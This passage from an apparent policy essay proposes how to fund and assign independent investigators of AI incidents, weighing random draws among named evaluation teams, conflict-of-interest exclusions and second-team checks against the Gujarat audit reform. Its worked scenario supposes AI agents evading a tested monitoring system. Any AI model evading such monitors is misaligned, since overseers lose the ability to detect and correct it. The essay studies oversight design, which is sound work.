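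The main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A company that disliked a report could leave the fund or press for a smaller budget, so the fund would still be somewhat dependent on the companies, as individual evaluators are now. A compulsory levy would be safer. The entry conditions would also have to cover incident investigation as well as red-teaming. Rotation deserves only modest confidence, because false reports were common in Gujarat even though it limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant.

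Like the reform that Gujarat adopted in 2015, the fund has central control over selection and pay but no systematic re-measurement. It should set aside money for a second team to check part of each investigation.

Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money, including regulators, insurers, large customers and an industry levy. They recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. They find insurers promising, since an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks will lose money. That reasoning is sound before an incident, but afterward the insurer may have to pay a claim and could prefer a finding that the policy does not cover the cause. An insurer should therefore help pay for routine audits but not choose the investigator.

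### Drawing lots among five teams

Random assignment is harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and all used the same procedures. Suppose OpenAI's agents evade a monitoring system that METR and Redwood have tested, and only five teams could investigate competently: METR, Redwood, Apollo, Transluce and a hypothetical university group that has never worked with OpenAI.

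| Rule on earlier work | Teams in the draw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | All five | A 40% chance of choosing a team that tested the failed safeguard |
| Exclude teams that tested or recommended the safeguard | Apollo, Transluce and the university group | A real draw among three |
| Exclude teams that worked for OpenAI in the past three years | The university group | No draw |

The middle rule is the best of the three, though it leaves only three teams. If Apollo's current work had also covered the monitoring system, only two would remain. These teams will often be busy. If each has a 50% chance of being free, there is a 12.5% chance that none is available and a 37.5% chance that only one is, so the authority would have a choice of teams only half the time.

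Even a random draw between two teams has some value, because neither can improve its chance of selection by being lenient. But a small pool makes it easy for a developer to stay on good terms with every team in it. Under random assignment, OpenAI could not choose its investigator, but it could still offer Apollo or Transluce another planned assessment, free credits or access to an unreleased model. Random assignment after incidents would therefore do much less to prevent leniency if developers still chose their evaluators for all other work. The same authority or fund should assign at least some of the routine work too.

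The authority also needs to test auditors' competence before it draws a name. If only five of the 40 auditors on a register could investigate an agent's behaviour, a random draw would pick a suitable one one time in eight. Dividing the register by specialty would help, but each draw would then include fewer auditors. Expert selection might be better than a lottery when an incident requires a rare skill, as long as the company does not make the choice and the authority publishes its reasons.

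Checks would need to be more frequent in AI than in Gujarat. If every job had a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor with 15 jobs a year would have about a 96% chance of at least one check that year, but an investigator with two jobs would have only a 36% chance. Because serious AI investigations are rare, a second team should check part of every one.

Accuracy bonuses would be risky because the second team could not re-measure the cause of an incident the way a college can re-measure soot. Paying investigators to agree with the second team could discourage them from reporting an unusual explanation, even a correct one. A bonus would be safer for tasks with known answers, such as finding false entries that an examiner added to a copy of the logs.

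An authority could draw a team for each AI developer every two years, before any incident, and have the team complete the contract and security checks immediately. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. When an incident occurred, the team could start securing evidence on the first day. If that team had tested the safeguard that failed, the authority would draw another team to judge the cause.
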